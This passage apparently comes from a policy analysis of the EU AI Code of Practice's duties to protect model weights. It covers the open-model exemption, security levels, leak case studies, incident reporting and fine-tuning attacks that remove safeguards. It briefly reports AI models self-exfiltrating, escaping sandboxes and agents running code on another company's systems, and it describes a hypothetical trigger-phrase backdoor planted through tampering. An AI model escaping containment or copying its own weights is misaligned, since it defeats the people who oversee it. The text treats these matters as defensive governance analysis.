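Record-keeping has a firmer basis in the Code. Under Measure 10.1, signatories record the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so they can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision that Commitment 6 doesn't apply is clearly one of these. The Model Report must also describe the Security Goal (the attackers the protections are meant to withstand) and the protections, so an exempt company would have to explain why it had none. The company doesn't have to submit the scores unless the Office asks for them.

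Finally, the company has to repeat the comparison. The Code sets no schedule, but the exemption is worded in the present tense, so it lasts only while the model is inferior and the comparator is downloadable. This matters particularly during training, because a new model starts out inferior to every serious open model but may overtake the best of them halfway through the run. If it does, the exemption ends, so the company needs its controls ready before then. It makes sense to repeat the comparison at the end of each training stage, after any change that gives the model new tools, and on any news that the comparator has gone offline.

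Passing the test removes only Commitment 6. The model's systemic risks must still be acceptable, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of such risks. The company also remains committed to reporting serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, which can include theft of the weights, it would have five days to report it after learning of the model's involvement.

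### An example with a split result

Suppose a signatory is six weeks from releasing a model and compares it with the strongest open model. It gives both models the same tools and uses versions of each that don't refuse requests.

| Test | Tasks | Company's model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 2,000 | 71% | 78% |
| Software engineering | 500 | 62% | 70% |
| Hazardous biology | 400 | 41% | 49% |
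| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 200 | 58% | 44% |
| Average | – | 58.0% | 60.25% |

The company's model is exempt if the two models are compared overall, because it trails the open model on three tests and on the average, but not if they are compared risk by risk, because it leads by 14 points on the cyber test. With 200 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A criminal who stole the model would have a better hacking tool than anyone could download, and Commitment 6 is meant to prevent that.

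The average is also easy to change by adding benchmarks. If the company added another cyber test with the same scores, its model would average 58.0% and the open model 57.0%. The exemption would then disappear even on the overall reading, although neither model had changed. A company free to choose its benchmarks could produce either result, which is another reason to look at each serious risk separately.

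In this case the company should keep protecting the weights. If it wants the exemption, it could wait for an open model that is also better at hacking, or reduce its own model's hacking ability and test again. It would still have to protect or securely delete any earlier version that retained the ability.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test is different

Readers are most likely to confuse the exemption with the comparison in Appendix 2, which lets a signatory do less work on a model that resembles one whose risks it already understands. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has very little extra to do for them.

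The first step is to find a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found acceptable and been covered in a Model Report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A signatory is presumed to know enough about its own models. For another company's model, this presumption applies only if the signatory has everything it would need for the full assessment, including the weights.

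The new model must then meet three conditions for the systemic risk in question. First, the signatory must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model's benchmark scores must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although small increases that add no material risk are allowed. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, or other reason, that suggests a material increase in risk. Zacherl's unofficial edition specifies benchmarks for both general and risk-specific capabilities, but the official text, which prevails, refers only to "relevant" benchmarks.

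| | Open-model exemption | "Similarly safe or safer" test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A systemic-risk model that anyone can download | A safe reference model, open or closed |
| Equal scores | Not enough | Enough |
| Scope | The model's "capabilities", without further detail | One systemic risk at a time |
| Justification in the Model Report | No express requirement | Required |
| If the comparator no longer qualifies | No grace period | Six months to find another or comply in full |
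| Effect | Removes Commitment 6 | Reduces evaluation and reporting; Commitment 6 stays |

If a model passes the Appendix 2 test for a risk, the signatory need not appoint independent external evaluators for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to the model to study it after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. It need not publish a summary of that report for a similarly safe or safer model. These exemptions do not affect the protection of the weights.

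The two tests can therefore give opposite answers for the same model. A small model may be similarly safe to its developer's closed flagship, but the small model's weights still need protection because nobody can download the flagship. Another model may be exempt from Commitment 6 because it is weaker than a foreign open model. If its developer knows too little about the foreign model to use it as a safe reference, the exempt model would still need the full external evaluation.

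### Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two releases in late 2026 show how the exemption might work. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and offered its weights for download under Amazon's own licence. Amazon has signed the Code, so during the 27 days between the releases it could have asked whether Kimi's release exempted it from protecting Ergo's weights.

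That question arises only if Ergo is a systemic-risk model. A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active per token. It would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model in 2026. Later training also counts towards the total, so Ergo could be above or below that threshold.

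Ergo's capabilities don't settle whether it is a systemic-risk model either. In the scores Amazon (2026) published with the release, Ergo nearly matches Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE (74.2 against 75.2) but falls far behind on a science benchmark (21.3 against 70.2). Amazon could use the science result to contest a classification based on compute. According to the FAR.AI talk, the Code's chairs have publicly suggested raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which Ergo would reach only if it were trained on about 300 trillion tokens. If Ergo is not a systemic-risk model, Amazon never had a duty under Article 55 to protect its weights and doesn't need the exemption.

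If it is a systemic-risk model, Kimi must be one too under the glossary. *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post and so a weak source, puts Kimi's active parameters at about 104 billion. At that size, Kimi would pass the compute threshold after training on roughly 16 trillion tokens. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3, so the compute used to train K3 also counts. The capability evidence is better. Kimi scored 55 at launch on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of several leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison. Kimi therefore probably qualifies as a comparator.

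Amazon's table allows a direct comparison:

| Test | Type | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Coding, Amazon's own | **65.4** | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Coding, Amazon's own | **20.5** | 13.1 |
| Code Quality | Coding, Amazon's own | **32.1** | 28.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding, public | **31.5** | 29.3 |
| DeepSWE | Coding, public | 74.2 | **77.9** |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding, public | 46.2 | **63.3** |
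| ProgramBench | Coding, public | 23.5 | **24.1** |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | **35.7** |
| FrontierML | Machine learning | 24.5 | **29.6** |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work | 70.0 | **73.3** |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Professional work | 86.2 | **89.0** |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | Professional work | 1615 | **1672** |

Kimi leads on eight of the twelve tests, including three of the seven coding tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also ranks it well ahead of Ergo on an overall index. If the models are compared on overall capability, Amazon could reasonably argue that Ergo was inferior and that Commitment 6 stopped applying to it on 4 November.

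The case that Ergo is inferior to Kimi has weaknesses. Three of Ergo's four leads come from tests that Amazon built itself and kept out of the training data, and Amazon calls these the most objective measure of how the model will perform. It also advertises that Ergo beats every open-weight model it tested on them. Amazon would find it awkward to then tell the AI Office that Kimi is the better model. The scores also come from mixed sources. On FrontierML, Amazon ran Ergo itself but took Kimi's result from a public leaderboard. The gap on ProgramBench is only 0.6 points, which could easily be noise.

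More importantly, none of the twelve tests is designed to measure hacking, weapons knowledge or manipulation. A model that leads in ordinary coding may not lead in hacking, because training can make it strong at one and weak at the other. Franzen's article says Kimi excels at software-security work, but it appeared before Ergo's release, so it doesn't compare the two. On the risk-by-risk reading, these scores cannot support the exemption, and Amazon would have needed separate tests of both models without their safeguards.

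Before 4 November, Amazon would have needed a different model to compare with Ergo. GLM 5.3, an open model already available in August, scores below Ergo on eleven of the twelve tests, and the table does not include Kimi K3. The exemption might therefore have covered less than four weeks, at the end of a period when Amazon already needed its controls in place. Switching them off for Ergo alone would have saved little, and Amazon may well have kept them on.

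Mistral Large 4 seems to suit the exemption better. It scores below Kimi on all twelve tests, often by a wide margin. Mistral has already published the model, so the exemption no longer matters for it, but a signatory with unpublished weights at that level would only need to add the tests for specific risks. That signatory could also expect to stay exempt for longer than a company whose model was close to the leading open one.

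### Comparators that disappear, leak or break the rules

The exemption doesn't necessarily end if the developer of the comparison model withdraws it. Copies of a popular model usually remain on other sites, and the Code doesn't require the original developer to host the download. If every public copy disappeared, the condition would no longer hold, and the company relying on the exemption would have to protect its own weights again at once, without the six-month grace period in Appendix 2. A prudent company would identify a second comparator in advance and keep its security controls working even while they aren't required.

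It is harder to decide whether a leaked model triggers the exemption. If stolen weights are on a file-sharing network that anyone can use, they are literally available for download, and a criminal can obtain them as easily as an official release, so both the wording and the purpose of the exemption suggest that the leak counts. But one company's security failure would then release every signatory with a weaker model from Commitment 6, and a company whose own flagship leaked could claim the exemption for its smaller models. A signatory might also be unable to test the leaked files lawfully, and any version available through the owner's API might differ from the leaked one. METR's phrase "available on the market" would exclude most leaks, but the Code does not use it. A signatory could argue that a leaked model qualifies, but it would be unwise to remove its protections because of a leak alone.

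The exemption applies even if the comparator's developer doesn't comply with EU law. Appendix 2 requires most reference models to have passed a risk assessment that the AI Office has received, while Commitment 6 requires only that the public can download the weights. A signatory can therefore rely on Kimi even though its developer, Moonshot, has not signed the Code. Even if the Commission restricted an open model on the EU market, copies would probably remain on servers elsewhere. The least careful publisher can thus lower the security requirements for everyone with a weaker model. Whether that is sensible depends on how much protecting weights still achieves once comparable models are public.

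### Providers that have not signed the Code

The Act itself contains no open-model exemption, so a non-signatory can use the comparison only as evidence of how much protection is adequate.

A non-signatory has more flexibility in some respects. It is not bound by the word "inferior" or by the Code's glossary, so it can argue that the theft of a model equal to an open one would add little risk. It can also point to several open models that together cover everything its own model can do, or to a capable open model below the compute threshold. A signatory in the same position gets no exemption and must define a Security Goal that covers at least outside criminals and insiders.

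This argument supports weaker protection better than it supports having none. A provider that left its weights on an open server would have to persuade the Commission that having no protection was adequate. A non-signatory with a model much weaker than Kimi would have a stronger case if it kept basic access controls and used the comparison to explain why it had not prepared for attacks by foreign intelligence services.

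## Protecting weights that are going to be published

A signatory that cannot use the open-model exemption must protect its weights until the day it posts them, even if it announced that day months in advance. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which the Code mentions as guidance, points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Protection before release therefore prevents only the harm that an early leak would cause and the planned release would not. That harm can be large or almost nothing, depending on how much the provider still has to do before release.

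### What an early leak would cost

The provider may still decide not to publish if it finds the model's systemic risks unacceptable, and much of the testing comes late. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations, so a company may have a finished model for about a month before it knows whether the risks are acceptable. Under METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a company would not openly release a model that could guide non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons capable of mass casualties. It would also have strong protection against theft in place before developing such a model. That order makes sense because the company can measure what the model can do only once there are weights to steal, and deciding not to publish would not undo a leak.

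Unfinished safeguards are a weaker reason to protect weights before release than they seem. Someone who steals the weights early may get a model without refusal training, but anyone can remove the refusals from the published model too, so the thief gains a few weeks and saves a little work. The theft matters more if the developer makes the release version safer by removing knowledge, for example by retraining it without hazardous biology papers. The stolen version would still contain that knowledge, and putting it back into the published one may be difficult.

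The servers that store the release version may also hold a larger model that the company intends to keep closed, or the helpful-only version. These still need protection after the launch, and an intruder who gets in through a poorly secured release folder may be able to reach them.

An intruder might alter the weights instead of stealing them, for instance so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Everyone who downloaded the model would then have the altered copy. The provider of a closed model could quickly replace the file on its own servers, but a publisher could only ask people to download a new one. RAND's report leaves tampering out of scope, and the Code's measures barely cover it beyond checking the training data. A publisher should therefore add its own precaution, such as computing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes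 if any part of a file changes) of the version it tested, storing the hash separately, and checking the files against it just before the upload.

Finally, other people may need time to prepare. The Code's possible safety mitigations include giving vetted users access through an API before releasing the weights. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the maintainers of widely used software could use it during that period to find and fix flaws in their code. A leak would give attackers the same model before the maintainers had finished.

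Just before launch, most of the reasons for protecting the weights no longer apply. If the company has completed its assessment, sent its Model Report and locked the final files, it would lose little from a leak beyond some publicity.

### The attackers a provider must plan for

Measure 6.1 of the Code, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, requires signatories' Security Goals to cover at least "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these as operations comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on a single target. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Since the budget doesn't have to cover that infrastructure, the full €1 million would pay ten people €25,000 a month each for four months.

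The goal must also include insider threats, a term the Code uses broadly to cover disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who got themselves hired, AI models that copy themselves out, and accidental leaks by people who meant no harm. Accidents deserve particular attention at a publisher because its staff, unlike those at a company with closed models, spend weeks preparing to put weights on a public website, and one wrong setting can release them early.

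These figures come almost word for word from RAND, which sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for stopping each. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
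| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The Code's minimum attacker is the one in the SL3 row, with euros in place of dollars. RAND says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" such an attacker. It makes a weaker claim for SL5, that such a system could plausibly be said to stop most attacks at that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since addressed SL5, but few publishers will need that level of security.

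The minimum does not cover every criminal group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a study of who might misuse open-weight models, puts the campaigns of the Conti ransomware gang in a tier of $1 million to $10 million. Measure 6.1 also covers "other expected threat actors", so a provider that expects a richer gang or a foreign intelligence service to try to steal the weights has to include them. Signatories must also consider the capabilities they expect the model to have, as well as its present ones.

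An intelligence service has less reason to steal a model that it could download for free in six weeks. A publisher can fairly use this to justify planning for SL3 instead of SL4, but only for the release version. The service may still want a related closed model on the next server, or a few weeks' use of a strong hacking model before anyone else has it. It may also want to tamper with a model that thousands of foreign companies are about to install. The argument fails if the company hasn't yet decided to publish.

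Some developers aim lower than SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets protection at roughly SL2 for certain weapons-related and cyber capabilities. According to that framework, the people the model would help most with such weapons have modest resources and probably couldn't carry out an SL3-class theft. But they could get the weights without stealing them if a more capable thief posted them online. A signatory also cannot set its Security Goal this way, because the Code requires protection against at least the same attacker for every model that Commitment 6 covers.

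It is unclear whether the industry meets the minimum. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The estimate covered only closed weights, and the speaker stressed that nobody publicly states which level they have reached. If it is still roughly right, the Code calls for somewhat more security than many laboratories have.

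### The measures in Appendix 4

To meet the Security Goal, signatories implement "appropriate" measures, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists 25 objectives in five groups, with at least one measure for achieving each objective.

The first group of measures is ordinary corporate security. Thieves usually start with a deceptive email or an unpatched laptop and work their way to the server that holds the weights. Equipment for this is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Signatories therefore filter email, install updates promptly, restrict removable media and ask for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. They also adopt "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even one from inside the building.

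The measures on unreleased weights are the core of the appendix. The first is a registry of every device and location where the weights are stored. The registry is hard to maintain because a training run regularly saves its state in case of a crash. A 90-day run that saves once a day leaves 90 copies unless somebody deletes them, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the standard routes of attack. The company also controls access to the registered devices and sets up alerts for any copying to a device it doesn't manage.

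Encryption makes a stolen file useless without its key. Under the Code, encryption should have at least 256-bit strength, which rules out guessing the key by trial and error, and the company should store the keys on a dedicated security chip. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so the company should decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. That way, no readable copy stays on a disk.

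Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use by keeping them in an area of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor can also prove to a remote computer which software is running, and the company can withhold the decryption key until it has that proof. The Code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate". Under the appendix, only staff who need to be in the data centre may enter it, and the company regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people and devices.

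A third group covers interfaces, the programs through which people and software use the weights. Only named people and approved software get access, the company reviews the list at least every six months, and security staff check the code for flaws. The company also limits how fast data can leave. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the interface limits output to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit barely affects legitimate users, because the text a model produces is far smaller than the weights.

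Unlike a closed developer, which can build a system that the full weights never leave, a publisher needs a route out for all 810 gigabytes, and an intruder could use it too. The sensible solution is to keep that route closed until launch, require two people to open it, and let through only files whose hash matches the approved version.

The Code lists these measures against insiders: background checks on employees and contractors who have or could reasonably obtain access to the weights, training in recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour, and checks for tampering in the training data. Models under test run inside sandboxes, which are environments with no route to the rest of the network. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that a capable model can escape a sandbox, so sandboxing shouldn't be the only barrier between a model and its own weights.

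The last group of measures tests whether the others work. It includes frequent simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws in public-facing systems, integrity tests of staff, and a security team that monitors and responds to alerts. Independent outside reviews are necessary only if the company lacks the expertise itself, but a company without that expertise may not realize it needs them.

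A company could carry out every measure in Appendix 4 and still fall short, because Measure 6.2 requires it to meet the Security Goal and the appendix is only part of that. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes several measures that Appendix 4 does not, such as two independent layers of security, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, and decoy systems that expose intruders. The Code goes further than RAND on confidential computing, which RAND introduces only at SL4 and only when available. The Code doesn't require companies to follow RAND, but the Model Report must explain how the protections meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's, so a publisher without a second layer of security should expect to be asked about it.

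### Substitutes and staging

The objectives in Appendix 4 are fixed, but a signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must then justify the substitute in its Model Report. For example, a company training on chips that don't support confidential computing could reserve those machines for one model, disconnect them from the office network, disable the tools that let administrators read memory, and record every login. Whether these measures are equivalent is a matter of judgement, and the company should have someone try to break through them before it relies on them.

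Sometimes the listed measure is too weak for a publisher. The French company in the earlier timeline finishes pre-training on 2 May and uploads the weights on 1 September. If it reviewed access every six months, those four months could pass without a review, even though evaluators, engineers and partners would be joining and leaving throughout. It would do better to review access at each handover and again in the week before launch.

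Measure 6.2 also lets signatories introduce the measures in stages, "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This suits a training run, because the weights are nearly worthless at the start. The French company could begin in February with the registry, encryption and access control, and have everything in place by the time pre-training ends. Some steps have to start before the model becomes more capable, such as background checks, which take weeks.

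The Code does not support relaxing security as a launch approaches. It ties its security stages to the model's capability, which is highest just before release, when the most people also handle the files. A thief gains less from stealing the model as the launch nears, because the period of early access is shorter, but launches can slip. If a company relaxed its controls in August for a September launch that was then delayed to December, its model would be left exposed in the meantime.

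### How weights have leaked

The best-known leaks involved people with legitimate access or simple mistakes, and none is known to have started with a break-in. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted it on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that the link was a torrent, which lets downloaders share files with each other without a central server. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, as a joke about the application process. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, but by then users had adapted the model to run on a laptop.

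Meta vetted the applicants for LLaMA, but once they had the files it could not control what they did with them. An application form and a licence may discourage copying, but they don't prevent it. To keep LLaMA among researchers, Meta would have had to keep the files on its own machines and let researchers use the model there.

In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral AI appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy was quantised (stored with fewer bits per parameter) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's origin. According to RAND, at least one of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, and arguably both, was an irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time.

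The most relevant case came in July 2024, when Meta was about to publish Llama 3.1 405B. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* attributes the leak of nearly 820 gigabytes of files to an accidental exposure on the model hub Hugging Face. That size fits the 810 gigabytes worked out above. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, according to thezvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, which puts it well above the EU's later threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model's test results seem to have leaked separately, within about a day of the files. A post on the investment platform Longport, which is weak evidence, traces them to a Microsoft page on GitHub.

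The early copy did little documented harm because Meta officially released the same model almost immediately afterward. The same mistake six weeks earlier would have been far worse if Meta's tests had then found something alarming.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, had a milder leak. Daws (2025), in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, reported that deleted repositories and configuration files had revealed the models' names, sizes and design before the launch. OpenAI took the leak lightly, and its *Introducing gpt-oss* includes a sample prompt that teases the model about the leaked details. No weights are known to have leaked, and a configuration file is of little use without them. But the configuration file came from the same kind of place as the Llama 3.1 files, so a company that finds its configuration files in public should immediately check what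 else is there.

These cases probably make theft look rarer than it is, because a leak to a forum is public, while a spy who copies a model has every reason to keep quiet. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those taking place, and that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. The cases are a good guide to accidents but provide little evidence about professional theft.

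### Copies outside the company

An open release depends on partners, many of whom want the weights before launch. When gpt-oss was released, users could download it immediately from Hugging Face, AWS, Azure and Databricks, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI debuts GPT-OSS with 120B and 20B parameter models*. Such a launch usually means that partners had the files in advance, although a host can also copy a public model within minutes. The Code has no separate rules for partners' copies, but its objective of accountability for copies extends to "all devices and locations". The signatory therefore has to include partners' copies in its registry and remains bound by its commitment to protect them.

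| Who has the copy | What to require | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Work on the provider's machines; named and vetted people | A login from an unknown account; an alert about copying |
| Cloud hosts | Encrypted files, with the key sent at launch; deletion if the launch is cancelled | The model in a price list, or a service that answers queries early |
| Chip makers | Dummy weights for speed tests; real ones only on isolated machines | Support for an unannounced model in public code |
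| Makers of compressed versions | Work on the provider's machines; a different watermark for each recipient | A smaller file under an unfamiliar name that answers like the unreleased model |
| Model hub (private repository) | Late upload; two people to make it public | A successful download from an account outside the team |

Evaluators need the deepest access. The Code calls for independent external evaluation of most systemic-risk models before release, and evaluators may need to see the model's internal calculations and use the version with the fewest safeguards. For an open-weight model, they should also try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, since users will. They can do all of this without taking away a copy of the weights. For evaluators who study a model after release, the Code mentions access through an API, on the provider's premises or on provider-supplied hardware, and the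 same methods work before release. Under the Code, evaluators must also have proper security protocols, and their right to adequate access doesn't override the background checks.

A host can store the encrypted files for weeks and receive the key on launch day. If the provider cancels the launch, it never sends the key. But the host can't test the service with the real model before launch. A provider that wants such a test should limit it to a few named engineers and a few days.

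For chip makers the provider can often avoid the risk altogether. How fast a model runs depends mostly on its shape, not on the values of its parameters, so engineers can do much of their tuning with random numbers of the right dimensions. They need the real weights only to confirm that the answers are still correct. (In some models the values determine which parts of the network are active, so the speed measurements will be slightly off.)

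Compression can't be tested on random numbers, because the test has to measure how much accuracy the real parameters lose. Compressed copies are also easier to steal. At four bits per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model shrinks from 810 gigabytes to about 203, and the time needed to copy it falls from nine days to a little over two days. The provider should make these versions itself or have the specialists work on the provider's machines. A watermark may show whose copy leaked, and that may make people more careful, but it can't undo a leak.

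A private repository on a model hub is the most dangerous place for the files, because changing one setting would publish them. The team should rehearse the launch with dummy files and upload the real ones as late as it can. Until launch, it should run an automatic check every few minutes that an anonymous visitor cannot download anything. The rehearsal and the check do not protect against a break-in at the hub, but a late upload shortens the time during which one could expose the weights. During the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

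### Reporting a theft or an early leak

If model weights are exfiltrated, the five-day reporting deadline applies, because Measure 9.3 expressly counts this as a serious cybersecurity breach. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report within 60 days. It keeps the records for at least five years.

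It is less clear whether this covers the early leak of a model about to be published. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights "from their secure storage" by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. This definition doesn't depend on whether the company planned to publish later, so a thief who copies the files in July has exfiltrated them even if the launch is in September. A partner's employee who posts them early has probably exfiltrated them too, since permission to use a copy doesn't include permission to distribute it.

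An accidental publication fits the definition less well. For example, an employee responsible for publishing the model might make the repository public a day early. The employee had authority to transfer the files, and the people who then download them are not taking them from secure storage. The Code elsewhere treats "accidental model leakage" as an insider threat, so such leaks should presumably be reportable in some cases. But a leak would have to count as a serious breach, and publishing an approved model one day early does not seem serious.

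A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue more broadly that theft alone is not a serious incident. The AI Act's definitions take precedence over the Code, and Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include theft of a model, and a theft that has not yet led to any of these consequences is hard to fit within it. The company could call the loss of its weights serious harm to property, but that would support a duty to report. However, signatories specifically promised to report exfiltration within five days, and that promise would mean very little if they could wait until someone used the stolen model to cause harm. The argument is stronger for a non-signatory, which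 is bound only by the Act.

A company should judge how serious a leak is by what it exposed that the planned release would not have. If the files were an unsafeguarded version, or the company hadn't finished assessing the risks, it should report the leak. If the files were identical to the approved release and got out an hour early, it probably needn't, though it should record the event and its reasons for not reporting. In doubtful cases the company has little to lose by reporting, since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the recitals on the Future of Life Institute's page. If it stays silent, it may later have to explain why.

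The planned release doesn't change the reporting deadline. If the French company discovers on 29 August that somebody copied its weights, the initial report is due by 3 September, two days after the scheduled upload on 1 September. Before the upload, the company should find out which versions the intruder took and whether the intruder changed any of the files due for release, even if that means missing the date.

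## Deciding to publish, and what remains to be done afterwards

Commitment 6 stops applying to a set of weights once anyone can download them. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, the signatory must otherwise protect the weights until it securely deletes them or they become exempt because a stronger open model exists. A signatory that keeps a leading model private may therefore have to protect its weights for years.

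On its own, that rule would let providers easily avoid a security duty by publishing the model. The Code compensates by setting demanding conditions for the decision to publish. A signatory may publish only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable, and it has to get that assessment right the first time. The provider of a closed model can correct a mistake by changing the model or switching it off, but open-weight models come with "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

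### What a signatory has to show before the upload

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory divides each of the Code's four specified risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains which tiers are acceptable and why, and adds a safety margin to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, later gains in capability, and people getting around the safeguards. Measure 4.2 lets the signatory proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with that margin included. Otherwise it must restrict or cancel the release, or add safeguards and assess the model again.

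Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. Signatories must take their release strategy into account, so refusal training that is good enough for a chat service may not be enough if the same model can be downloaded. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must match the skill of likely misusers, who can retrain the model if it is open. Under Appendix 3.3, they should also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

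Suppose the French company from the earlier timeline draws a tier boundary at 60% on a test of hazardous biology and uses a margin of five points. The version it plans to publish scores 4%, because it refuses most of the questions. Without refusals the model scores 47%, and after further training on biology it scores 56%. The company might still be able to offer this model through an API, if it could show that its filters and monitoring kept customers well below those higher scores. It could not publish the weights, because 56% plus the margin is 61%, which is above the boundary.

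The Code sets neither the boundary nor the margin, so a company eager to publish could choose lenient ones. The main check is the Model Report, which must justify both choices. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model's full capabilities are drawn out, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A publisher should use a wider margin than the provider of a closed model, because its decision has to hold up against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

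### Safeguards that stay behind on the server

Many safeguards for a closed model are separate programs on the provider's servers. They are not part of the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

| Safeguard | While only the provider runs the model | Once copies circulate |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Check every query | Work only if the person running the copy installs them |
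| Account bans | Cut off a misuser | There is no account to close |
| Usage logs | Can reveal patterns of misuse | Cover only the provider's own service |
| Safety updates | Reach all users at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal or recall | Ends access | Stops new downloads from the provider's page |
| Licence terms | The provider can cut off access | The provider can only go to court |
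| Refusal training | Users can attack it only through their requests | Users can train it away |
| Knowledge left out of training | Users can supply it in a request | Users can also train it back in |

Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model as possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither has much effect once the weights are published. Licences are weak too. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The remaining options are the safeguards inside the weights, listed in the last two rows of the table.

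### How well safeguards inside the model hold up

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model, first to stop it refusing requests and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

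After retraining, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one test about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

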